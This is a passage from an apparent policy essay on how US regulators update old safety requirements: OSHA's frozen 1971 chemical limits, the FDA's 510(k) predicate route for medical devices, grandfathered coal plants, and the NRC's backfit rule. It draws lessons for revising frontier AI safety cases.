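In 1995 OSHA tried again on a much smaller scale. Working with NIOSH, it picked 60 priority substances, narrowed them to 20, and called a meeting of employers and unions. Almost everyone there agreed that the limits needed updating, but no group fully supported OSHA's plan. OSHA then chose seven chemicals for detailed study: glutaraldehyde, carbon disulfide, hydrazine, perchloroethylene, manganese, trimellitic anhydride and chloroprene.

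After several years of risk assessments and site visits, OSHA dropped the project without changing any limits. Exposures to some of the chemicals, including carbon disulfide and hydrazine, had fallen substantially since 1989, and some firms had voluntarily brought exposures down to safe levels. For other chemicals, finishing the analysis of technology and cost would have taken too much of OSHA's resources.

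### How much the burden of proof explains

The burden of proof is the most obvious explanation for the freeze, and a better one than simple opposition from industry. Employers' groups helped defeat the 1989 rule, and courts can also block revisions. But most of those who might have blocked a revision said they wanted one, including the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, which wrote to the Labor Department in 2011 in support of updating the limits.

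The weak first limits do not seem to have prevented stronger ones. The 1989 rule covered 212 chemicals that already had a weaker limit and 164 that had none, and both groups lost their new limits in the same ruling. If a weak limit were the main obstacle to a strong one, the chemicals with no limit should have been easier to regulate afterwards, but there is little sign that they were. By OSHA's count, the ordinary procedure has produced complete standards with new limits for 16 substances since 1970. Without the 1971 shortcut, most of the original 400 chemicals would probably have no federal limit today.

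Those 16 substances also show that OSHA can meet the burden when it regulates one chemical at a time. Some of the difficulty may be self-imposed. OSHA says it has "generally pursued a conservative course" since 1992, which suggests that it sometimes proves more than a court would require. In 2009, for example, a different appeals court let OSHA show that a standard was technologically feasible by analyzing a type of activity across many industries instead of analyzing each industry separately.

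ACGIH's list is a useful comparison because ACGIH had access to much the same science and kept changing its limits. ACGIH considers only health, does not have to show that anyone can afford to meet its limits, and does not intend them to become law. This made the limits much easier to revise, but the same informality allowed ACGIH to rely on the unpublished company claims that Castleman and Ziem criticised.

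A light burden of proof does not ensure that limits are updated, because an agency still has to act. NIOSH only gives advice, so it does not have to satisfy the courts as OSHA does. Yet it is only now replacing its 1972 recommendations on workplace carbon monoxide, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Proposed Federal Update Would Shift Carbon Monoxide Guidance* (2026).

For AI safety cases, it therefore matters who bears the burden of proof when requirements are revised. The developer bears it at first, but it could easily shift to the regulator. A regulator that has accepted one kind of evidence will be in OSHA's position if it must prove that evidence inadequate before it can ask for more.

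### Falling exposures and stricter limits elsewhere

Workplaces can get safer even when the legal limit stays the same. Many large companies use stricter internal limits than OSHA's, and exposure to carbon disulfide and hydrazine fell without any lasting change in the law. The unchanged limits may therefore have done less harm than the figure of 683 deaths a year suggests.

Regulation may have contributed to these improvements. The 1989 limits stayed in force until March 1993, and employers had until the end of 1992 to install ventilation and other permanent controls, so many had probably bought the equipment before the limits ended. The remaining firms no longer had to buy it, and their workers were presumably the ones who most needed a legal limit.

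Some old limits have also become harder to enforce. One limits dust to 20 million particles per cubic foot of air. OSHA relied on weighing the dust instead of counting particles, and argued that 3 milligrams per cubic metre was comparable. The Eleventh Circuit later rejected this argument because OSHA lacked adequate evidence that the two limits were equivalent.

States can set stricter limits than the federal government. The 1992 ruling did not directly bind the states and territories that run their own workplace safety programmes, and some kept enforcing the 1989 limits. California has the longest list of its own limits. It sets them under legal requirements for risk and feasibility that OSHA regards as no less protective than the federal ones. So it seems a regulator required to consider risk and feasibility can still update its limits more often than OSHA does.

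But even California is slow to update its limits. Its limit for trichloroethylene, a solvent that causes cancer, dates from 1988. In November 2026 the state's standards board proposed cutting it by about 99 percent (*California Proposes Much Lower Worker Exposure Limit for Cancer-Causing TCE*, Occupational Health & Safety, 2026).

| Limit for trichloroethylene | Status | Average over a shift |
|---|---|---|
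| Federal OSHA, 1971 | In force | 100 ppm |
| Federal OSHA, 1989 | Struck down in 1992 | 50 ppm |
| NIOSH, as of 1989 | Advice only | 25 ppm |
| California, 1988 | In force | 25 ppm |
| California, 2026 | Proposed | 0.24 ppm |

The Californian board calculated that a full career at 25 ppm would cause 106 cancers per 1,000 workers, and the federal limit allows four times that concentration. OSHA could surely show that this risk is significant, since it is more than a hundred times the 1-in-1,000 risk that the Supreme Court used as an illustration. Proving that a lower limit is feasible for each industry that uses the solvent would take more resources.

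When OSHA defended the 1989 rule in court, it promised to include trichloroethylene in its next round of updates. The judges gave the promise no weight because it was not part of the original rule. The next round was the project on seven chemicals, which did not include trichloroethylene.

### OSHA's position in 2025 and 2026

On its website, OSHA still describes many of its limits as "outdated and inadequate for ensuring protection of worker health". It recommends that employers consider the limits from California, NIOSH and ACGIH, which it publishes in tables next to its own. When OSHA introduced the tables in 2013, its head, David Michaels, called them "strictly informational and enforcement neutral", as ISHN reported. Employers can therefore disregard the recommended limits without violating OSHA's own.

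Recent changes have mostly concerned the substances that OSHA has regulated individually. In July 2025 it proposed replacing many of the respirator requirements specific to chemicals such as asbestos, benzene and lead with its general respirator standard. OSHA argued that this would remove duplication without reducing protection, but an advisory committee had concerns (Jenner & Block, *OSHA Advisory Committee Raises Concerns Over Agency’s Respirator Standard Overhaul*, 2026). In July 2026 OSHA reopened 14 of the proposals for comment (AIHA, *14 OSHA Rulemaking Records Reopen After Advisory Committee Recommendations*, 2026). There is still disagreement over whether the proposals amount to loosening.

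OSHA had also been planning to revise the blood-lead level at which employers must take a worker off jobs with lead exposure, but it removed that item from its agenda in September 2025, according to J. J. Keller's *OSHA releases long-awaited Spring 2025 regulatory agenda* (2025). J. J. Keller's *OSHA publishes long-awaited Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists the long-term items on the July 2026 agenda, which include two changes to the silica standard but no general update of the 1971 limits.

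## US medical devices approved by comparison with earlier ones

The 1971 chemical limits were numbers, so it was easy to see that they had not changed. In 1976, the US Congress set a different kind of first requirement for medical devices, which allowed a new device to be sold if it was similar enough to an old one. That test is still in force, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which applies it, now asks for far more evidence than it once did.

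### The exception that became the main route

Before the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, the FDA generally did not review devices before they went on sale. The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), a review that the FDA commissioned from an independent advisory body, explains how the law sorted devices into three classes:

- Class I devices, such as toothbrushes, follow general rules on matters like labelling and manufacturing.
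- Class II devices, such as infusion pumps, also had to meet performance standards, which the FDA was going to write.
- Class III devices sustain life or carry a potentially unreasonable risk. They need premarket approval, for which the manufacturer has to provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective.

A new device went into Class III automatically unless it was "substantially equivalent" to a type of device sold before 28 May 1976. Congress included this exception so that companies already in the market would not have an advantage while the FDA set up the new system. A company claiming equivalence had to notify the FDA 90 days before selling the device, under section 510(k) of the food and drug law, and the route is still called 510(k). The older device in the comparison is called the predicate.

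Regulators grant premarket approval if a device is reasonably safe and effective, but they grant 510(k) clearance if it is equivalent to another device, whose safety nobody may ever have assessed. Expert panels assigned the pre-1976 devices to classes based on the risks of each type, but did not evaluate individual products.

Very little of the 1976 plan worked. In *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, the fullest defence of the 510(k) route, Shapiro (2014) concedes that the FDA took 14 years just to classify the existing devices and wrote very few performance standards. Without standards, makers of Class II devices had to show little more than equivalence. In the 2013 fiscal year, the FDA cleared 2,895 devices through 510(k) and granted 44 premarket approvals.

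Many high-risk (Class III) devices also entered the market through 510(k). If a type had been on sale before 1976, new versions could use 510(k) until the FDA required premarket approval for that type. In the first decade, more than 80 percent of new Class III devices entered this way. In 1990 Congress told the FDA to require premarket approval for the remaining types or reclassify them, but the Institute of Medicine found that 25 types were still unresolved in 2011.

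### How later devices became predicates

The FDA also let companies cite devices that it had itself cleared after 1976. By 1989 it was worried that a court would forbid this and force many more devices into premarket approval, so it asked Congress to approve the practice. The Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990 did so. Under the Act, a new device is equivalent if it has the same intended use as its predicate and meets one of two conditions:

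1. it has the same technological characteristics; or
2. it has different ones, but they raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the company's data show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate.

This let companies make a device better than its predicate without losing the claim to equivalence, and a congressional report predicted that the standard would "evolve slowly" as products improved. But companies did not have to choose the best predicate, or even one still on sale. The FDA estimated that 29 percent of cleared devices had never reached the market or had since left it, and all of these could serve as predicates.

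The test's strictness depends on what counts as a different question. Kessler and Phillips (2010), in *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process*, explain that FDA reviewers look for new *types* of question. A new plastic in a surgical mesh raises the question of whether the body will tolerate it, but earlier plastics raised the same question, so the mesh can usually stay on the 510(k) route. The FDA does reject some comparisons. It decided that machines developed in the 1980s to break up kidney stones with shock waves from outside the body were not equivalent to the older steel jaws for crushing bladder stones, and required premarket approval for them.

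### From hernia mesh to pelvic implants

Surgical mesh is an example of what the test allows. The meshes on sale before 1976 included Mersilene, a polyester mesh that surgeons had used for hernias since 1954. In the 1990s companies began to sell mesh to support the urethra in women with incontinence, and later to treat pelvic organ prolapse, in which the bladder, womb or bowel drops into the vagina. The companies' filings record most of the steps. Boston Scientific's *SURGICAL FABRICS* (1996) covers the ProteGen sling, Innolitics' *PUBOUURETHRAL SLING* reproduces the filing for Ethicon's TVT sling, and Ethicon's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness* (2008) covers the Prolift prolapse kit.

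| Device | Predicates | Difference accepted | Evidence in the public filing | What came later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProteGen, 1996 | Mersilene and four other products | From hernia repair to the pelvic floor | Bench tests, no details | Erosion through the vaginal wall; recall |
| TVT, 1998 | ProteGen | Polypropylene tape instead of collagen-impregnated material | "Clinical evaluations", no figures | Fairly reassuring trial results for slings of this kind |
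| Gynemesh PS, early 2000s | Earlier meshes | A mesh labelled for pelvic floor repair | No laboratory tests; published clinical literature | Became a predicate for Prolift |
| Prolift, 2008 | Gynemesh PS and others | A full kit for prolapse surgery | No published randomised trial yet | First such trial a year after clearance |

Ethicon argued briefly that TVT was technologically the same as ProteGen because "both are meshes that provide pubourethral support", and that any differences raised no new questions. A year after the FDA cleared TVT, a study of 34 women with ProteGen implants found that half the devices had eroded through the vaginal wall. Boston Scientific recalled 20,000 ProteGen devices (Heneghan and Jefferson, 2023, *Trans vaginal mesh. Part 1*), but the FDA went on clearing vaginal meshes.

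TVT turned out much better than its predicate, ProteGen. Equivalence to ProteGen should have been a reason for alarm, but it was a poor guide to how TVT would perform because the two devices had less in common than the filing implied.

Mesh used to repair pelvic organ prolapse may make the prolapse less likely to return, but women who receive it need another operation and suffer bladder damage more often than women who don't. In *Trials of transvaginal mesh devices for pelvic organ prolapse*, Heneghan, Goldacre and colleagues traced 61 mesh devices back to two earlier devices, Mersilene and ProteGen, and found no clinical trial evidence in any of the filings. For products that were later tested in randomised trials, the first trial was published a median of five years after clearance.

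In 2012 the FDA tried to get the missing evidence by ordering manufacturers to study vaginal mesh devices already on sale. Five years later, Heneghan, Aronson and colleagues (2017) checked 119 orders for *Transvaginal mesh failure*. In 79 cases the company had stopped selling the device, and in 26 it had changed the stated use so that the order no longer applied. Only seven studies were recruiting patients, and none had reported results. Withdrawing the products protected future patients, but women who already had the implants learned almost nothing about them. The paper also reports that by 2017 there were more than 100,000 lawsuits over vaginal mesh.

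### How small differences add up

If a new device could be up to 10 percent riskier than its predicate before tests detected the difference, and every generation used the whole margin, the seventh successor would carry almost twice the original's risk (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95), even though every device had passed its comparison. This is a worst case, since manufacturers also fix faults. But reviewers compare each device with its predicate, not with the first device in the chain, so the comparison would not reveal the cumulative increase.

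In *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, Zargar and Carr (2018) studied all 77 surgical meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015. The 74 that named their predicates, the earlier devices they were compared with, had a median of 33 ancestors over an average of seven generations. Zargar and Carr could trace 52 of them back to meshes sold before 1976, and the other 22 led back to devices with no predicate on record. Eleven meshes had more than 100 descendants each, and the FDA's public files contained no clinical data for any of the eleven.

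Manufacturers largely decide for themselves when a series of small modifications to a cleared device is significant enough to need a new filing, so the product on sale may differ a good deal from the one the FDA reviewed. They can also stretch the comparison by taking the intended use from one predicate and the technology from another. An FDA analysis found that devices citing more than five predicates had a higher average rate of adverse-event reports.

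DePuy's ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip, had a longer chain of predecessors than the meshes. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced it through 95 devices over more than five decades. The FDA cleared the hip without a clinical study. About 13 percent of patients who received it in England and Wales needed another operation within five years, more than four times the rate for hip replacements in general.

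But predicates can't be the whole explanation for the ASR XL hip, because it went on sale in Europe in 2003, two years before it did in the United States, according to *Halo and spillover effect illustrations for selected beneficial medical devices and drugs*. European law used no predicates and required each product to satisfy a set of "essential principles" on its own, yet the hip was still allowed on sale. Neither system required enough clinical evidence before sale.

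### Recalled predicates

A recall does not usually disqualify a predicate. The law excludes a device only if the FDA removed it from the market or a court found it adulterated or misbranded, but companies carry out most recalls voluntarily. Zargar and Carr found that 12 of the 74 meshes (16 percent) descended from at least one of three meshes that companies had recalled for serious design or material flaws. One was the Composix Kugel hernia patch, whose ring could break and perforate the bowel. *Are Surgeons Going to Be Left Holding the Bag?* reports that the manufacturer recalled more than 137,000 of these patches.

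A device whose clearance traces back to a recalled device does not necessarily share its flaw. A mesh that copied the Kugel's fabric but not its ring, for example, would not have had the Kugel's main problem. Finding out means checking the new device's design for the specific flaw, which the legal test does not require.

Recall statistics are harder to interpret than either side admits. Shapiro discusses a 2011 study by Zuckerman and colleagues of 113 of the most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009. Devices cleared through 510(k) accounted for 80 (71 percent) and devices with premarket approval for 21 (19 percent), and the study concluded that premarket approval was the safer standard. Shapiro objects that about 98 percent of the devices the FDA reviews use 510(k). On those figures, a device with premarket approval was about 13 times as likely to have a serious recall. The objection is sound,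 but the figures don't show that 510(k) is the safer standard either, because the riskiest devices need premarket approval.

Comparing devices within the 510(k) route is more informative. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* reports that 4.3 percent of cleared devices relied on a predicate with an ongoing recall, and that devices with recalled predicates were more likely to be recalled themselves. Inherited flaws could explain this, but so could the type of device, because a type with many recalls will have many recalled predicates even if no flaw passes from one device to the next. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* reports that companies have recalled 10.8 percent of surgical meshes and similar tissue products, more than double the rate for lasers and energy devices.

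### The proposal to replace the test, and the defence

The Institute of Medicine concluded in 2011 that the 510(k) route could not become a real check on safety and effectiveness as long as a device could pass by being equivalent to any previously cleared device. It advised the FDA to stop spending money on improving the route and to collect the information needed for a new system covering a device's whole life. The FDA said it would keep and improve the route, and the device industry also opposed replacing it.

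One reason was capacity, since moving even a tenth of the 2013 clearances into premarket approval would have multiplied the number of approvals more than sevenfold. The Institute had not proposed that, but it had no definite alternative either, and said the available information was not good enough to design one. Companies also had a stake in the existing system. Shapiro compares past clearances to legal precedents, which let a company predict what evidence the FDA will want, and Kessler and Phillips note that a clearance helps small firms attract investors.

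There are good arguments for 510(k). The Institute itself said that it saw no public-health crisis, and it did not claim that any particular cleared device was unsafe. Most companies also don't rely on very old products. In a sample of 200 clearances, Shapiro found that the median predicate was about four and a half years old. The FDA also asks for much more evidence than it used to. Early filings could simply describe the new device alongside the old one, whereas some now contain thousands of pages of test data, and reviewers often ask for tests that address problems with earlier devices of the same type. Even so, the FDA requests clinical data for fewer than 10 percent of filings.

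Shapiro also argues, much less convincingly, that the FDA would know if cleared devices were causing a crisis. The Institute found that information on how devices performed after sale was too poor to be a useful guide to their safety, and it was registries in Australia and Britain that exposed the problems with the ASR XL. The absence of a visible crisis does suggest that most cleared devices are tolerable, since doctors would notice if large numbers of them failed quickly, but it is little evidence against slow or uncommon harms.

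The amount of evidence grew while the kind of comparison stayed the same. Increasing returns would produce this pattern, with reviewers, companies and investors all building on the test they already had. The outcome was still better than for OSHA's limits, because the FDA could ask for more evidence without a change in the law, and the company had to produce the data.

### Repairs since 1990

The 1990 Act replaced compulsory performance standards for Class II with optional "special controls", such as patient registries or guidelines on clinical data. These help only if the FDA writes them. By 2010 the FDA had cleared 547 filings for surgical mesh without making special controls for mesh a priority. In its 1999 guidance on mesh, it asked for tests of tensile and burst strength but not of repeated loading, according to *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair*.

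The FDA can also move a type of device into a higher class, and since 2012 it has had a simpler procedure for doing so. In January 2016 it moved mesh for vaginal prolapse surgery into Class III, 17 years after the ProteGen recall. It required premarket approval for metal-on-metal hips the same year. Reclassification forces the company to show that the device is safe, but it deals with one type at a time, and in both of these cases it came after many patients had been hurt.

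A more ambitious idea was to let companies avoid the comparison. In Medtech Insight's *A No-Predicate 510(k) Future?*, Jeffrey Shuren, then head of the FDA's device centre, predicted that an optional route would become the "pathway of choice" for many companies. The FDA created this route in 2019 for certain well-understood types of device, which can meet published performance criteria instead of being tested directly against a predicate. This revives part of the 1976 plan and has the same bottleneck, because the FDA has to write criteria for each type. In 2023 the FDA also published draft guidance encouraging companies to avoid predicates with design-related recalls or known safety problems. But such guidance is not binding, and the law still lets companies choose any eligible predicate.

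Most AI-enabled medical devices also reach the US market through 510(k). Software is especially easy to change gradually after clearance, and in 2022 Congress explicitly authorized the FDA to approve a plan of future changes in advance, so that a company can make them without a new filing. The FDA therefore reviews planned changes, but it has to judge them before they are built.

The legal test remains. In its standard clearance letter, the FDA still refers to devices sold before 28 May 1976.

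### A safety case that compares a model with the last one

The AI equivalent would be a safety case whose main claim is that a new model is no riskier than its predecessor. This claim is attractive because a developer can run the same tests on both models without estimating the absolute risk of either. If reviewers accept it, models released before the requirement began would become the baseline, as the pre-1976 meshes did, and would be assumed acceptable because they were already in use.

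Months of ordinary use provide some evidence about a model, as decades of surgery did about mesh. This evidence can show that common failures are tolerable, but it shows very little about a catastrophe with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, which is the type of risk that frontier safety cases mainly address.

Chains would also grow much faster. A developer that releases four models a year would be seven generations from its starting point in under two years. A new mesh usually does the same job as the old one, but developers build new models to do things the old ones could not. Reviewers would constantly have to decide whether a new ability raises a new type of question, and a commercial release would depend on the answer.

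Comparison is still reasonable for a small update to a model that has its own full safety case, but the device record suggests some conditions. Reviewers could compare every update with that fully assessed model instead of the latest version, and require a new full case once the total change passes a set limit. They would also need to record which safety cases depend on which others. In 2011 the FDA's data systems could not trace the chains of comparisons behind its clearances, so when a device turned out to be dangerous, the agency had no quick way to find the later devices cleared by comparison with it.

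## Applying new requirements to plants already in operation

New requirements often exempt existing products, plants or firms, a practice known as grandfathering. When the US medical device law took effect in 1976, products already on the market could stay there. Boeing could sell new versions of the 737 partly on the basis of the original model's certification, and European law gives AI models already on the market extra time to comply.

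The owner of an existing plant can argue that the regulator approved it and that investors put up money on that basis. If regulators could change the terms whenever they liked, lenders would charge more to finance the next plant. Refitting also tends to cost more than building the same feature in from the start, because workers may have to cut through finished walls while the plant earns nothing. Exempting existing plants also makes a new rule easier to pass. Their owners often have enough influence to act as the veto player in the bargaining model described earlier, but they have little reason to block a rule that exempts them. They may even favor it, since it raises costs for new competitors.

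### Coal plants under the Clean Air Act

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set emission standards for new power plants. A large coal unit begun after August 1971 could emit at most 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of fuel. Older units did not have to meet this standard unless their owners modified them in a way that raised emissions. States could still limit older units' emissions to meet local air quality targets. Supporters of the exemption expected the old plants to wear out and close.

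But the exemption gave owners a reason to keep old plants open, so a strict standard for new plants could leave the air dirtier than no standard at all. Suppose an old plant produces power at $40 per megawatt-hour and emits 10 units of pollution, while a new one would cost $38 and emit 6. With no rule, the owner would replace the old plant. If the government limits new plants to 2 units, which raises their cost to $45, the owner keeps the old plant and pollution stays at 10 instead of falling to 6.

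There is reasonable evidence that stricter rules for new plants slow the replacement of old ones. Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue reported this effect in 1993, using data on 44 electric utilities from 1969 to 1983. They did not find that the extra age of the equipment had a statistically significant effect on emissions.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body of the US Congress, reported in 2012 that units dating from 1978 or earlier produced 45 percent of fossil fuel electricity in 2010 but 75 percent of the sulphur dioxide from fossil fuel units. The older units emitted about 3.6 times as much sulphur dioxide per unit of electricity as the newer ones. The exemption explains only part of that gap, because many of the newer units burn gas.

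The EPA let owners carry out "routine" maintenance without losing the exemption, and the agency and owners spent decades in court over what counted as routine. Bushnell and Wolfram found in 2012 that when the EPA enforced this limit more strictly, owners of exempt plants cut their capital spending, with no clear effect on emissions. Owners may decide not to improve a plant if doing so would end its exemption.

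Congress brought the older plants under a national limit in 1990 by capping total sulphur dioxide emissions and letting companies trade allowances. An owner could fit a scrubber, burn cleaner coal or buy allowances, so the government did not have to decide which old plants were worth refitting.

### Informal changes to nuclear plants

In the 1970s and early 1980s, the US nuclear regulator changed the requirements for existing plants so often, and so informally, that it could not say how many changes it had made. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over licensing from the Atomic Energy Commission in the mid-1970s, calls a new or changed requirement for an approved plant a backfit.

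Accidents prompted many of the new requirements for operating plants. In 1975, a seven-hour fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled critical safety systems. The NRC already had general fire standards, but no document describing what a utility had to do to meet them. Its staff wrote detailed guidance in 1976 and urged existing plants to adopt it. Many did, but some issues remained unresolved at about 20 plants, so the NRC issued a binding rule in 1980.

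After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, investigators found that the utility's staff training and emergency response had been inadequate. The NRC then required utilities to build emergency operations facilities, from which staff could monitor the plant and inform the public during an accident. The requirement applied to operating plants as well as those under construction.

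A 1970 regulation let the regulator impose a backfit if it found that the change would give "substantial additional protection". According to GAO's *Process for Backfitting Changes in Nuclear Plants Has Improved* (1985), the regulator had formally used this power only once, in 1973, at Indian Point Unit 1 near New York City. The owner closed the plant instead of paying for the changes.

Usually NRC staff raised a question while reviewing an operating licence, and the utility made the change because a delay would have cost more than the equipment. GAO examined 29 backfits in detail and found that seven came from new or revised regulations and 22 from staff guidance that utilities were officially free to ignore. The NRC's most senior staff official said publicly that there were as many as 87 ways to pass new requirements to utilities.

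Utilities estimated that backfits had cost up to $90 million at each of the 35 oldest plants, and a separate survey put the average at about $55 million for 41 plants through 1982. Some of the changes did little good. Two utilities installed instruments costing about $100,000 per plant to measure a chemical that helps control the nuclear reaction, and the NRC later decided that the accidents the instruments were meant to guard against posed no significant risk to the public. A revised test made emergency diesel generators less reliable. In 1981 the NRC concluded that the pace of new requirements had become a possible safety problem, partly because utilities were putting off major maintenance to keep up.

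This is a good argument for checking backfits before imposing them, but weak evidence that most were a waste, because there was no estimate of total benefits to compare with the costs. GAO also pointed out that some of what utilities called backfits only made plants comply with their existing licences. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, opposed new restrictions on backfitting for a similar reason.

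### The backfit rule

In 1981 the NRC began requiring senior managers to review proposed backfits, but staff kept imposing changes outside the new system because they disagreed about what counted as a backfit. In October 1985 a revised rule defined the term and required an analysis of benefits and costs.

A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 1987, after a challenge by the Union of Concerned Scientists. *Backfitting Guidelines* (Allison, Conran and Trottier, 1990) explains that the rule left unclear whether the NRC could consider cost when deciding what protection the public must have. The NRC issued a clearer version in 1988, and the court upheld it. That version, with later amendments, is still the basis of the current regulation, 10 CFR 50.109 (eCFR, *Backfitting*). The regulation allows the NRC to impose a backfit on any of three grounds.

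| Ground for the backfit | What the NRC must find | Does cost count? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety improvement | A substantial increase in overall protection, at a justified cost | Yes |
| Compliance | The plant does not meet its licence, NRC rules or its owner's written commitments | No |
| Adequate protection | The change is needed for adequate protection, or the NRC is redefining what level is adequate | No |

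If a change is necessary for adequate protection, the NRC has to require it. Cost can still affect how the owner makes the change. For example, if two kinds of pump would both give adequate protection, the owner can normally choose the cheaper one. If the NRC has to specify which pump to use, it may also consider price.

The rule therefore protects owners from expensive changes with modest benefits, but not from changes the NRC considers essential. This gives the NRC an advantage over OSHA, which had to show that every new chemical limit was feasible, no matter how dangerous the old one was. But "adequate protection" has no fixed numerical definition, so the rule's effect depends heavily on the commissioners. A cautious commission can raise the standard without considering cost, while one that is satisfied with existing plants can treat nearly every proposal as an optional improvement and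 ask for a cost analysis.

### A worked example

Suppose the NRC is considering a $5 million change to one reactor that would reduce its core-damage frequency, the estimated yearly chance of severe damage to the fuel, by 1 in 100,000. Suppose also that such an accident would expose the public to 2 million person-rem, the same total dose as 2 million people receiving one rem each. NRC guidance from 2022 values each person-rem avoided at $5,200, before later adjustments for inflation.

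The expected dose avoided each year is 2,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 20 person-rem, which is worth 20 × $5,200 = $104,000. Over 20 years of operation that comes to about $2.1 million, and over 60 years to about $6.2 million. So the $5 million change passes only if the plant has at least about 48 years of operation left.

This calculation counts a benefit in the sixtieth year as much as one today. The NRC normally discounts future benefits, and its *List of Regulatory Actions That Rely Upon the Qualitative Consideration of Factors* gives results at discount rates of 3 and 7 percent a year.

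| Discount rate | Benefit over 20 years | Benefit over 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.1 million | $6.2 million |
| 3 percent | $1.5 million | $2.9 million |
| 7 percent | $1.1 million | $1.5 million |

With discounting, the change fails even for the plant with 60 years left. At 3 percent, it would fail even if the plant ran forever, because $104,000 a year in perpetuity is worth only about $3.5 million today. A real analysis would also count damage to property, which could easily change the result. Besides passing on cost, a change must increase protection substantially. A $500 change that made almost no difference to safety would fail however good its ratio of benefits to costs.

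The result also depends on how recently the NRC updated its inputs. From 1995 until the 2022 guidance, its standard value for a person-rem was $2,000. At that value, the undiscounted benefit over 60 years is only $2.4 million, so the same change would have failed. This is a form of drift, in which inflation made the backfit test harder to pass even though its wording stayed the same.

No one can check the figure of 1 in 100,000 by observation, because across 100 similar reactors the change would prevent only about one accident every thousand years. Engineers can still estimate it from decades of data on how often pumps and valves fail. A similar test for frontier AI would require an estimate of how much a safeguard reduces the risk of catastrophe, and there are no comparable data to base one on. If the regulator had to supply that estimate, it would probably lose most disputes over whether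 to require a safeguard.

### Decisions after Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami cut off power and cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. A year later the NRC issued three orders to US plants without applying the cost test. It justified two of them as necessary for adequate protection. One required equipment and plans to keep fuel cool after an event worse than the plant's designers had assumed, and the other required reliable vents on reactors similar in design to those at Fukushima. The third order required instruments to measure the water level in pools of used fuel. The NRC exempted this order from the backfit rule because it considered the change a significant safety improvement.

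In 2013 the NRC went further and required vents that would still work after the core had melted. This time it relied on the cost test, although the quantified costs exceeded the quantified benefits by $50 million to $77 million for one of the two reactor types affected. It decided that other considerations made up the difference, including defence in depth, which means having several independent layers of protection. It had adopted its 2009 security rules in a similar way, with net costs of $590 million to $857 million and no dollar estimate of the benefits.

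So the test is more flexible than the arithmetic suggests, but only if the commissioners want to use that flexibility. NRC staff had also recommended filters on the vents, which many European reactors already had. The commissioners did not order them in 2013, and in 2015 they ended work on a possible rule.

### Ten-yearly reviews in Europe

European regulators can reopen an old approval without waiting for an accident. Under a 2014 amendment to the EU's nuclear safety directive, every operator must reassess the safety of its plant at least once every ten years. The operator first checks that the plant still meets its original design requirements, then looks for further improvements based on ageing, operating experience, new research and newer international standards. New plants must meet a stricter safety objective, which also serves as a reference for "reasonably practicable" improvements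 to older plants. Britain has a similar review every ten years.

An improvement may still be impracticable because it is too expensive. The two systems differ mainly in who does the work. In the American system, the NRC has to identify a change and, unless an exception applies, show that it is worth the money. In Europe, the operator has to compare its plant with current knowledge and tell the regulator what it will do about the gaps. French regulators used the fourth round of these reviews to set conditions for running 32 of the country's oldest reactors beyond 40 years, aiming to bring their safety closer to that of the newest design.

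The NRC has long maintained that continuous inspection and its power to impose backfits achieve the same result as a formal review every ten years. Severe accidents are too rare for accident records to show whether this is true. However, the NRC needs a reason to examine each issue, whereas European operators must carry out the review even if nothing has gone wrong.

A ten-year cycle would be too long for AI models, which companies often replace within a year or two, but a regulator could shorten the interval and keep the same division of work. Refitting should also be easier, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can add a monitor or withdraw the model for far less than it costs to rebuild part of a reactor. There is therefore less reason to exempt existing models. This does not hold for models whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) are already public,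 because nobody can recall the copies and a later safety-case requirement would do little about them.

### US revisions in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. Some of the resulting changes were final by early December 2026, but those that would most affect existing plants were still proposals.

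| Change | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sunset dates for rules the NRC considers obsolete | Final in part, January 2026 |
| Use of government test data in reactor applications | Final, October 2026 |
| Faster hearings on contested licences | Final, October 2026 |
| Fewer reviews by the independent safety committee | Direct final rule, November 2026; still open to comment |
| Removal of the duty to keep radiation as low as reasonably achievable | Proposed, July 2026 |
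| Licence renewals of 40 years instead of 20 | Proposed, July 2026 |
| New procedure for changing requirements at existing plants | Proposed, September 2026 |

The NRC used a direct final rule for the sunset dates, which let it skip the proposal stage but required it to withdraw any part that drew serious objections. It completed the rule in January 2026 after withdrawing part of it, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). A separate NRC proposal would let lapse the requirement that designers of new reactors assess the impact of a large aircraft, according to American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO* (2025). The timeline gives April 2026 as the date for that rule.

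Under a sunset clause, a rule lapses unless it is renewed. This helps a reformer who wants a stricter rule only if whoever can block that rule finds having no rule unacceptable. In this case, the agency picked which rules should expire, and it picked the ones it no longer wanted.

The October rule on test data lets companies support an application with results from demonstration reactors run by the Department of Energy or the Department of War. This is a little like citing a predicate for a medical device, but the safeguards are stronger. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that applicants must still meet every NRC requirement and identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. The other October rule aims to resolve most contested licensing cases in about a year. Neither rule clearly loosens requirements, although faster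 hearings give opponents less time to find problems.

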